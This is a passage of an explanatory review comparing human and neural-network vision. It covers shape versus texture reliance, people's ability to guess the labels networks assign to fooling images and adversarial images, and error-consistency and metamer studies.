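Burgert and colleagues developed a test that works with any network. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories and made four damaged versions of each:

- **Without global shape:** they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Without local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
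- **Without texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours that are both nearby and similar in colour. This smooths fur or grass but keeps strong edges.
- **Without colour:** they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose a category name from a list. They could press "not clear" instead of guessing. Using names rather than icons avoided one objection to the cue-conflict experiment. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category, and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 50%.

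The table gives the share of accuracy on the original photographs that people and networks kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
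| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed, but little more than a quarter when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape. Modern training, with longer schedules and more heavily altered images, more than doubled the accuracy that the same design kept without local shape. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

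Relative to people's losses, though, the standard ResNet-50 does depend heavily on texture. It lost 20.5% of its accuracy when texture was removed, about ten times the 2.1% that people lost. When local shape was removed, it lost 72.4%, about three times people's 23.7%. The gap in percentage points is wider for local shape, so whether the network is unusually dependent on texture varies with the comparison used.

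The choice of photographs also affects the results. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, and these can probably withstand more damage than typical photographs. When the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still did more damage, and 88% of classes depended more on it than on texture, but texture mattered more than the curated photographs had suggested. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, which makes sense given their distinctive textures.

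The 50% threshold had less effect. With the highest-scoring category counted as the answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 scored 84.0% without texture and 36.1% without local shape. ConvNeXtV2's score without local shape rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human figure.

### Satellite images and medical scans

The same network architecture can rely on different features depending on the images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of high-resolution satellite and aerial photographs. These networks lost a lot of accuracy when the bilateral filter removed texture, and were less sensitive to shuffled tiles than networks trained on everyday photographs. Many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, have no characteristic outline and look like textures from above.

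For networks trained on medical images, colour mattered most in most datasets. Networks trained on satellite images lost less accuracy when texture or colour was removed if they had first been trained on ImageNet, with the loss reduced by up to 20% in some cases. Reliance on texture therefore seems to depend largely on what separates the classes in the training images.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that these losses can't show whether a network relies more on shape or on texture. A large fall in accuracy can mean that the network needed the missing information, or that the operation destroyed a lot of information. There is no obvious way to decide how much blurring is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling. Measures of edges and fine detail don't solve this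 either. When the researchers moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, its scores for preserved shape fell sharply, although it obviously still showed the same thing.

They therefore proposed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart. It works as follows:

1. Describe each undamaged photograph by a long list of numbers that record the strength of detail at several scales, in 21 regions of the image and in each colour channel. A fixed formula (a wavelet transform) computes these numbers, so no neural network is involved.
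2. Compress each list to at most 512 numbers, then find the directions, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Measure separability as J = S_B / S_W. S_B is the scatter between categories, which is large when their averages lie far apart. S_W is the scatter within categories, which is large when images of the same category differ a lot.
4. Apply an operation, such as blurring, to all the photographs, place the results in the same space without refitting it, and compute J again.

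The index is then

SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(undamaged).

If J falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25, and if it falls from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75. An operation that leaves the categories as distinct as before has an SDI of 0.

Jiang and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories, but changed both operations. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours whether or not they are similar. They disrupted shape with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid laid over the image and smoothly stretches the picture between them. They applied each operation at many strengths and plotted the share of accuracy each network kept against the SDI.

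At comparable SDI values, all five convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy after blur than after distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape. Matching the SDI values seems to have affected the result for the EfficientNet, which kept more of its accuracy after blur (75.5%) than after distortion (72.7%) when each operation was tested at a single representative setting, without matching. At those settings, the ResNet-50 kept 64.1% after blur and 72.3% after distortion.

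The objection to unmatched comparisons is sound, and the human results support it. If people's accuracy losses roughly indicate how much useful information an operation destroys, the 6 × 6 shuffle destroyed far more than the bilateral filter. But the SDI is a doubtful remedy, because it fits the separating directions to the same 800 photographs that it uses as the undamaged baseline. With up to 512 numbers per photograph, some of the separation will be accidental, and even a harmless change to the images could reduce it. The SDI would then partly measure how far an operation moves the images in this space, whether or not it makes them harder to recognise.

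J is also unaffected by changes of scale. If an operation halves every distance between images, S_B and S_W both fall to a quarter and J stays the same. Blur weakens fine detail in every photograph, so the SDI could understate the damage. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these would have the same problem if they use the same space. Two useful checks would be to compute the SDI of the five-pixel shift, which should be close to zero, and to fit the directions on half of the photographs and measure separation on the other half.

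### What the operations add and what else they remove

Shuffling tiles adds straight edges where unrelated tiles meet, and it mixes pieces of background with pieces of the object. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the edges by copying only the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with these lines and 6.9% with real shuffling. With a 4 × 4 grid, it scored 80.9% and 54.8%. The lines alone reduced its accuracy by 40% to 50% as much as shuffling did. They affected ConvNeXtV2 much less. It scored 91.1% with the 8 × 8 lines and 34.7% with real shuffling.

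If the same proportion applies to the 6 × 6 grid, roughly 40 of the 72 points that the standard ResNet-50 lost would be due to something other than the lines. That is still about twice the loss from removing texture. The estimate is crude, because the lines also interrupt real contours and the two effects may not be additive.

Added edges may also explain some of the benefit of modern training. The modern ResNet-50 was trained on images in which rectangles had been blanked out or replaced with parts of other photographs, so its training images already contained artificial straight edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the operations and such training images may affect the results.

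Both ways of removing texture may also bias the results, in opposite directions. By the researchers' own measures, on which an undamaged image scores 100%, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while a typical Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape. Because the filter removed only part of the texture, Burgert and colleagues may have understated how much networks need it. The blur removed more texture, but it also softened eyes, spokes and other small parts that people would call shape, so Jiang and colleagues may have overstated how much networks need texture.

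These damaged images also differ from the photographs the networks were trained on. A network may misclassify a blurred photograph of a dog because it never learned to use the information that remains, rather than because too little remains. Retraining on blurred photographs would not show why the original network failed, since the retrained network may use different features.

### Which shape, and which texture?

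The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies disrupt different kinds of shape. Grid distortion bends an object's outline and changes its proportions, but an eye or a wheel can stay in one piece, though warped. It is probably more like the 3 × 3 shuffle, which leaves many parts intact, than the 6 × 6 shuffle, which cuts through most of them. Burgert and colleagues found that seven of the eight convolutional networks lost slightly more accuracy from the bilateral filter than from the 3 × 3 shuffle. Both studies are therefore consistent with convolutional networks relying most on local shape, and a little more on texture than on global shape.

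The order also depends on how texture is distinguished from local shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Kim and colleagues, who made the REFINED-BIAS test, define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. Under the second definition, a zebra's stripes are texture however wide they are. But a bilateral filter mostly preserves the stripes because they have strong edges, so a network that recognises a filtered zebra by its stripes would count as not needing texture. A 37-pixel tile can also cut through a coarse pattern like honeycomb, and the resulting errors would count as reliance on shape.

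Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture cues, but in their own test they also found no strong preference for texture in an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Does texture reliance explain confident static?

ViT-B/16 kept 63.6% of its accuracy without local shape and 92.1% without texture, while the standard ResNet-50 kept 27.6% and 79.5%. Although the transformer relies less on fine local patterns, which are all that static contains, it was easier to fool than ResNet-50 with every search for fooling images that Gupta and colleagues tried. SPOOF, which changes one colour value at a time, needed only about 13,700 of its 50,000 steps per class to bring the transformer's median confidence to 95%. The results so far go against the expectation that networks relying less on fine local patterns would be harder to fool.

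This suggests that reliance on texture or local patterns is not the main reason classifiers give confident labels to static. It may matter more for the patterned images, but the transformer was easier to fool with those too.

The comparison is not decisive, because the two studies probably tested different networks under the same names. Burgert and colleagues trained the standard ResNet-50 themselves and took the transformer from the software library timm, while Gupta and colleagues took both networks from another library, torchvision. With local shape removed, a change in training alone raised the ResNet-50's score from 27.6% to 61.8%, close to the transformer's 63.6%. If the torchvision ResNet-50 behaves more like the modern version, Gupta and colleagues' two networks may hardly differ in their reliance on local patterns. The comparison also rests on a single transformer, which differs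 from ResNet-50 in many other ways.

Removing a feature from photographs also tests something different from searching for images that fool the network. A network could label photographs almost as well without fine detail and still respond strongly to fine detail on its own.

A better test would run the same search on two ResNet-50s that differ only in training, one standard and one modern. If reliance on local patterns makes static more convincing, the modern network should be harder to fool. The test should compare logits as well as confidence, because the modern recipe uses label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label about 90% confidence instead of 100%. Label smoothing could lower the network's confidence in static for reasons unrelated to texture.

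## Can people guess the label a network gives to static?

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they did not test this on people. The result of such a test depends on how the question is asked. Hardly anyone would call a round golden blob a "bagel" in free naming, where people come up with the answer themselves, but many would pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" in a forced choice, where the answers are fixed.

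In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight forced-choice experiments on published images that had fooled networks. They recruited 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a new group for each experiment. In seven of them, they told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers. In the other, they asked "What is this?" and offered a list of labels.

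In the table, a person is above chance if they matched the network more often than expected from guessing. An image is above chance if more people matched the network on it than expected from guessing. The counts of people exclude those who quit early or clicked through too quickly.

| Images | Options | People | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPPN patterns | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% |
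| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% |
| Same patterns, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% |
| 8 images of evolved static | The eight images, for a given label | 167 | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% |
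| 106 rendered 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% |

Asking people to choose between the network's first and second labels tested whether they were only matching superficial features. A person can prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because the blob is golden, but colour doesn't help them choose between "bagel" and "pretzel", AlexNet's second choice. People still tended to pick the first choice, although they did so for fewer of the images.

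The static experiment reversed the task. People saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and picked the best match from eight images of directly encoded static. They matched six of the eight images to the network's label more often than to any other label. Zhou and Firestone noticed that each image contains a small "object", often near the centre, which a viewer can make out by looking very closely.

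People also did better on later static trials than on earlier ones. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images helps. Elimination may explain part of the gain, since all eight images stayed on the screen and people could rule out those they had already matched confidently. But elimination would not help someone who recognised nothing, so people must have seen something in the static.

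### Is a choice from a list a fair test?

Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants spontaneously recognised most of the images. They argue that the comparison with a network is still fair, because a network also picks the best label from a list. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but an ordinary classifier has no way to express that difference. Its label "bagel" may mean only that the image is more like a bagel than like the other 999 classes, and a person who chooses "bagel" from a list is giving the same kind of answer.

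This is a good argument about the label, but it doesn't explain the confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest that if each person's answer counted as a vote, and a softmax turned the votes into probabilities, people could also produce "high confidence" on static. But the result would depend almost entirely on how the votes were scaled. If 167 people voted on eight options and one option led each of the others by ten votes, softmax would give that option 99.97% using vote counts, but only 13.2% using vote shares. An even split would give each option 12.5%.

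Researchers still disagree about how best to test people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested 19 people on distorted photographs, used a fixed list of 16 classes because that resembles how a network is evaluated. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button, because an ordinary forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses when an image contains little information. The button shows when people recognise nothing, but it makes their task less like that of an ordinary classifier, which has no such option. Asking people to name the image freely before offering them the list and the button would show how much of their agreement with the network comes from the list itself.

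### Beating chance without seeing much

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how Zhou and Firestone had summarised it. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, and half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance.

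The measured figures of 88% and 90% are far higher than 45%, so people did better than guessing. But these figures count everyone who beat chance, so a person who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counts as much as one who matched it on all 48. Average agreement was only about 10%, or five images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

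The next table gives the average agreement Dujmović and colleagues calculated for each experiment. The last column corrects for guessing with the standard formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, this is the share of images on which they did know it.

| Experiment | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
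| CPPN patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48.4% |
| CPPN patterns, first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23.2% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Evolved static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Altered digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 73.5% | 50% | 47.0% |
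| 3D objects | 59.6% | 50% | 19.1% |

The same 48 patterns give 48% in the first row and 8% in the third. People apparently knew enough to reject a random label for about half of the patterns, but could seldom pick the network's label out of 48. If they had either recognised a pattern or seen nothing in it, the two figures would be about equal. For example, a golden colour and a curve rule out "baseball" but leave several other labels.

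Agreement also varied widely between images. It was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns when people chose from all the labels. At the other extreme, the "chainlink fence" pattern looks like a chain-link fence, and the "computer keyboard" contains repeating rectangles. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked people's answers to each pattern by popularity, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average. Zhou and Firestone had reported that it was among the five most popular for 63% of the patterns, against about 10% by chance. These results are compatible because a few patterns for which hardly anyone chose the network's label can strongly affect the average rank.

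In his published peer review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone wrote that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and that Nguyen had since told them the phrase might have been an overstatement. He compared that claim to one that a diet is "totally" ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if each loses only a little. Zhou and Firestone's data do refute the claim about the images, but they don't show that people see what the network sees. Showing that would require people to choose the network's label over others that fit the picture about equally well.

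### Harder foils, other images

Dujmović and colleagues tested this by changing the foils, the wrong labels offered beside the network's. They used ten of the 48 patterns, with four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw random foils from the original set, and another 100 saw foils naming objects that shared a visible feature with the pattern. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network called "volcano", those foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

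On average, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% with similar ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network could have chosen any of these foils, but it gave its own label over 99% confidence. The researchers picked the similar foils by eye, which was bound to make the task hard, but using random foils is just as arbitrary and makes it easy. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), the conference paper that preceded this study, reported that agreement could range from well below to well above chance depending on the choice of images and labels.

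People's success depended as much on the choice of image as on the alternative labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterns for each of ten classes, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. New participants then chose between the network's label and three random ones. They scored well above chance on the patterns rated most like their class and below chance on those rated least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. So people agreeing with the network on one "penguin" pattern doesn't mean that they share its concept of a penguin.

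In two further experiments, people did no better than guessing on static:

- **Static evolved for digits.** With ten options, 198 people agreed with the network on about 26% of the images evolved for ImageNet classes. On the digit images, agreement was barely above the 10% expected from guessing for CPPN patterns, and at chance for static.
- **Static made by gradient steps.** The researchers started from random pixels and changed them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen ImageNet class over 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three such images with five photographs of the class and picked the one that matched. Overall agreement was at chance, and no single image was significantly above it.

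Whether people can guess the label of static therefore seems to depend on how it was made, even though a network confidently labels both evolved and gradient-made static for ImageNet. The eight evolved images in Zhou and Firestone's experiment probably come from the small minority of classes for which the original search succeeded. A rough blob of the right colour may be enough to trigger those classes, and people can use that cue too. Gradient steps adjust all the pixels together and can reach high confidence without producing such a blob.

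Networks of different designs usually disagree about evolved patterns, so people's failure to match a single network means little. Dujmović and colleagues therefore picked 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, with a median confidence of 92.6%. Much as before, people scored above chance when the alternative labels were random and slightly below chance when they were similar. They also agreed more with one another than with the networks. However, one of the researchers had first removed images that looked like their class, which must have lowered people's agreement with the networks.

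### Photographs altered a little

People may also respond to the much fainter patterns in adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They had altered some photographs to make ten networks choose the wrong class. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they had added a first layer that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. The changes were up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, enough to notice.

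Most people made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on clean ones. Any added noise could have caused this by making the image harder to see, so the researchers also tested photographs with the same change flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Some people were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. Accuracy was lower on the altered photographs than on the clean ones in 69 of these combinations, and lower than on the photographs with the flipped change in 61.

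In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the change pushed them towards a particular wrong answer.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what is probably the same brief-viewing experiment, since the number of people and the group sizes are identical. They estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95% confidence interval), a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). They caution that a large change may simply cover up important parts of the animal. Even with unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of the altered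 photographs, against 8.9% of the controls.

Their other experiments used smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels and had no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each experiment had almost 400 participants.

| The two versions | Choices of the predicted version, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Altered to look more, or less, like its own class | 3 to 5 points |
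| Altered towards another class, or the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards one wrong class, or towards another | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most convincing. People might see two versions of the same picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some trials they had to say which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted version would choose the same picture for both questions, and so score 50%.

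The effect is reliable but very small. In this last experiment, with changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Corrected for guessing, these figures are 4% and about 71%. Distinguishing 52% from 50% with reasonable certainty takes roughly 2,500 choices, so nobody would notice the effect in their own answers.

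This result suggests that "invisible" is slightly too strong a word for the hidden patterns in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, whose changes were also about two brightness levels. That applies at least to patterns that fool several networks at once, as the changes made by Veerabadran and colleagues did. These researchers think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. When they compared changes made with attention-based networks (such as vision transformers) and with convolutional networks, people chose the attention-based version 10 to 13 points more often than an even split. The attention-based changes contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (a rank correlation of 0.16).

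A forced choice of this kind can show that an image contains information that shifts people's and networks' answers in the same direction. It doesn't show that people use this information to recognise a cat in ordinary life, where the animal's visible shape is enough to identify it. Nor does it show that people and networks use the same cue. Changing an image towards "cat" may alter many features at once, and people may respond to a faint outline while the network responds mostly to fine texture.

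### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhou and Firestone's experiments directly in recent years, but two related studies compare people with networks on altered or artificial images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify CIFAR-10 pictures that have been altered to fool networks, and concludes that networks are closer to human performance than researchers had thought. These errors alone are weak evidence that people and networks use the same cues, because a large enough change makes a 32 × 32 picture hard for anyone to recognise. Better evidence would be people choosing the same wrong class as the network.

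In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network labelled a picture "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The networks matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

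The four networks in the study had to average about 50% agreement with people, because on every picture one of the two networks being compared had to match the person and the other had to differ. Scores near 50% therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That gap may be wider than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were selected for being contentious.

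Reznik and colleagues avoided images without a recognisable object. Earlier work had changed pixels directly to make robust networks disagree with one another, and the results often looked like fooling images. Reznik and colleagues regard a confident label on such an image as a clear difference from people, but a less direct test of where a network draws the line between two classes, because the network was never trained to separate objects from non-objects.

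## Do networks and people share visual concepts?

When people guess the labels of fooling images, they judge pictures unlike those that they or the networks normally see. Whether people and networks share a concept such as "lion" is a wider question, because they could match in four ways. They could give ordinary photographs the same labels. They could make mistakes on the same difficult images. They could have the same invariances, treating the same images as equivalent, as a person does with a lion seen from the left and from the right. Or they could agree on which objects are alike, for instance that a lion is more like a tiger than a teapot. A network could match people in some of these ways but not others, and researchers measure each one differently.

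### Labels and mistakes

Networks and people largely agree on the labels of ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann report in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that both were about 96% accurate at sorting unmodified ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories. This agreement is weak evidence that they share concepts, because two observers who are each right 96% of the time must both be right on at least 92% of the images, even if they never make a mistake on the same one. They could also reach the same label from different features, such as the outline and the rind of a pineapple, which usually appear together.

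Mistakes reveal more, but two observers can make the same mistakes by chance. Error consistency corrects for this. If observers 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and answer independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is on average

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share actually measured, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

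For two observers who are both 80% accurate, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On 100 photographs, each makes 20 mistakes, and κ depends on how many of these they share:

| Photographs both get wrong | Photographs both get right | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a rate of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's result, while answering independently on the rest. A κ of 0.375 corresponds to copying on 37.5% of images.

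The measure records only whether an answer is right. A network that calls a blurred cat "truck" and a person who calls it "dog" count as agreeing, because both are wrong.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks made much the same mistakes as one another, but not the same mistakes as people. On cue-conflict images, the error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks had lower error consistency with people, although that comparison involved only two people.

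The gap on cue-conflict images is partly a result of the scoring. Gavrikov and colleagues, who found that vision-language models make errors more like people's than ImageNet-trained networks do, explain that any answer other than the shape counts as an error. A network that follows texture is therefore wrong on most of the images, and its lower accuracy than people's limits κ. Kim and colleagues found that people could name the shape in 78% of such images and convolutional networks in about 20%. With those accuracies, κ could be at most about 0.13, even if people recognised every shape that the network did. The low score is therefore partly another measure of these networks' low shape bias.

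### What larger models changed

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. Ninety people took part, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives averages over the 17 sets for some of the networks.

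| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 1 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ViT-L (a vision transformer) | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
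| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks, well above people on average, but its mistakes were hardly more like people's than AlexNet's were. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people. Its large training set can't be the whole reason, because Noisy Student had one of similar size. Using CLIP to relabel ImageNet and training a ResNet-50 on the new labels did not make the network's errors more human-like.

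The average combines two patterns. On twelve of the sets, models were more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their mistakes more human-like. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, outline drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. Part of this difference may arise because the highest possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as it moves further above it.

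A network's mistakes seem to depend more on its training data than on its design. On outline drawings, the error consistency was 0.68 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, but only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s when one had trained on stylised images. But on silhouettes the figures were 0.71 and 0.67, so different training data doesn't always change the mistakes much.

Many of the differences between individual networks are too small to interpret. The table in the 2021 study includes two ResNet-50s from different sources, both with ordinary training, whose error consistency with people was 0.208 and 0.178. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for all 52 networks, every interval overlapped with those of the networks ranked next to it. Their reanalysis still found that people make mistakes more like one another's than like a network's. Klein and colleagues recommend at least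 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough mistakes to compare.

Newer tests still find a gap between networks and people. *LAION-C* reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 and calls the remaining differences quite large. But only one person saw each image, so the experiment couldn't measure how consistent two people would be on the same images.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 images after sorting the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They left out conditions in which people were only guessing, because mistakes there are uninformative. Convolutional networks' mistakes were more human-like than vision transformers' on mildly distorted images, but less so on badly distorted ones. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like,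 but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level. A mildly distorted image can lead people and networks to the same wrong answer, which implies that they use some of the same evidence. People agreed less on their wrong answers as the distortion grew.

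The latest models show the first signs of a match. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, had an error consistency with people at least as high as the average between two people. The other thirty had a lower error consistency, with a median of 78% of that average.

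The four results are promising but uncertain. Eighty images are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and with 45 models the highest scores are probably partly due to chance. Silhouettes were also among the five sets on which more accurate models already made more human-like mistakes in 2021. The study therefore doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who tested older models on many kinds of distortion. It does show that the gap isn't inevitable for recognising objects by outline.

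### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Two observers can make the same mistakes and still differ in which images they treat as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph does, although its pixels may be quite different. The procedure has four steps:

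1. Choose a photograph and a layer of the network, and record the layer's activations.
2. Start from random noise and use gradient steps to change the pixels until the layer's activations match the recorded ones.
3. Check that the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph.
4. Ask people to name the new image by choosing from a list of categories.

If the network ignored only changes that people also ignore, people would recognise the metamers. People could generally recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, whether or not the network was trained with labels. The same was true of networks that process sound. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not remove the difference between networks and people.

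Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers. Their accuracy on a model's metamers was a good predictor of people's accuracy. Much of what one network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and recognising the objects does not require ignoring it.

A metamer reproduces a photograph's activations across a whole layer of the network. Every later layer works from those activations, so the network has practically no information left to tell the two images apart. An unrecognisable metamer from a late layer is therefore a fooling image if the network is confident about the original photograph. It is a stricter match than static found by a search, because the search raises only the probability of a class, and the activations inside the network may be unlike those for any photograph. Ilyas and colleagues made noise-like metamers of this kind by matching a network's last hidden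 layer.

The network's confidence in a label for static might be a side effect of activations that are far larger than normal or that combine in unusual ways. But when an image is optimised to closely match a lion photograph's activations in a chosen layer, those activations are normal for a lion, so the explanation must lie in what the earlier layers discard or mix together. The network may still keep some of the information people use, such as what separates real lions from real tigers, even though an optimiser can produce the same activations from patterns that never occur in photographs.

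Metamers show only one kind of mismatch, where people can tell apart some images that a network treats as equivalent. Adversarial examples show the reverse, where a network distinguishes between images that look the same to people.

### Which objects are alike?

Researchers can use an odd-one-out task to compare people's judgements of similarity with a network's, without needing names for the objects. A person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. A network turns each picture into a vector, and researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors. The two objects with the highest cosine form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. If the cosines are 0.8 for lion and tiger, 0.3 for lion and teapot, and 0.2 for tiger and teapot, the teapot is the odd one out.

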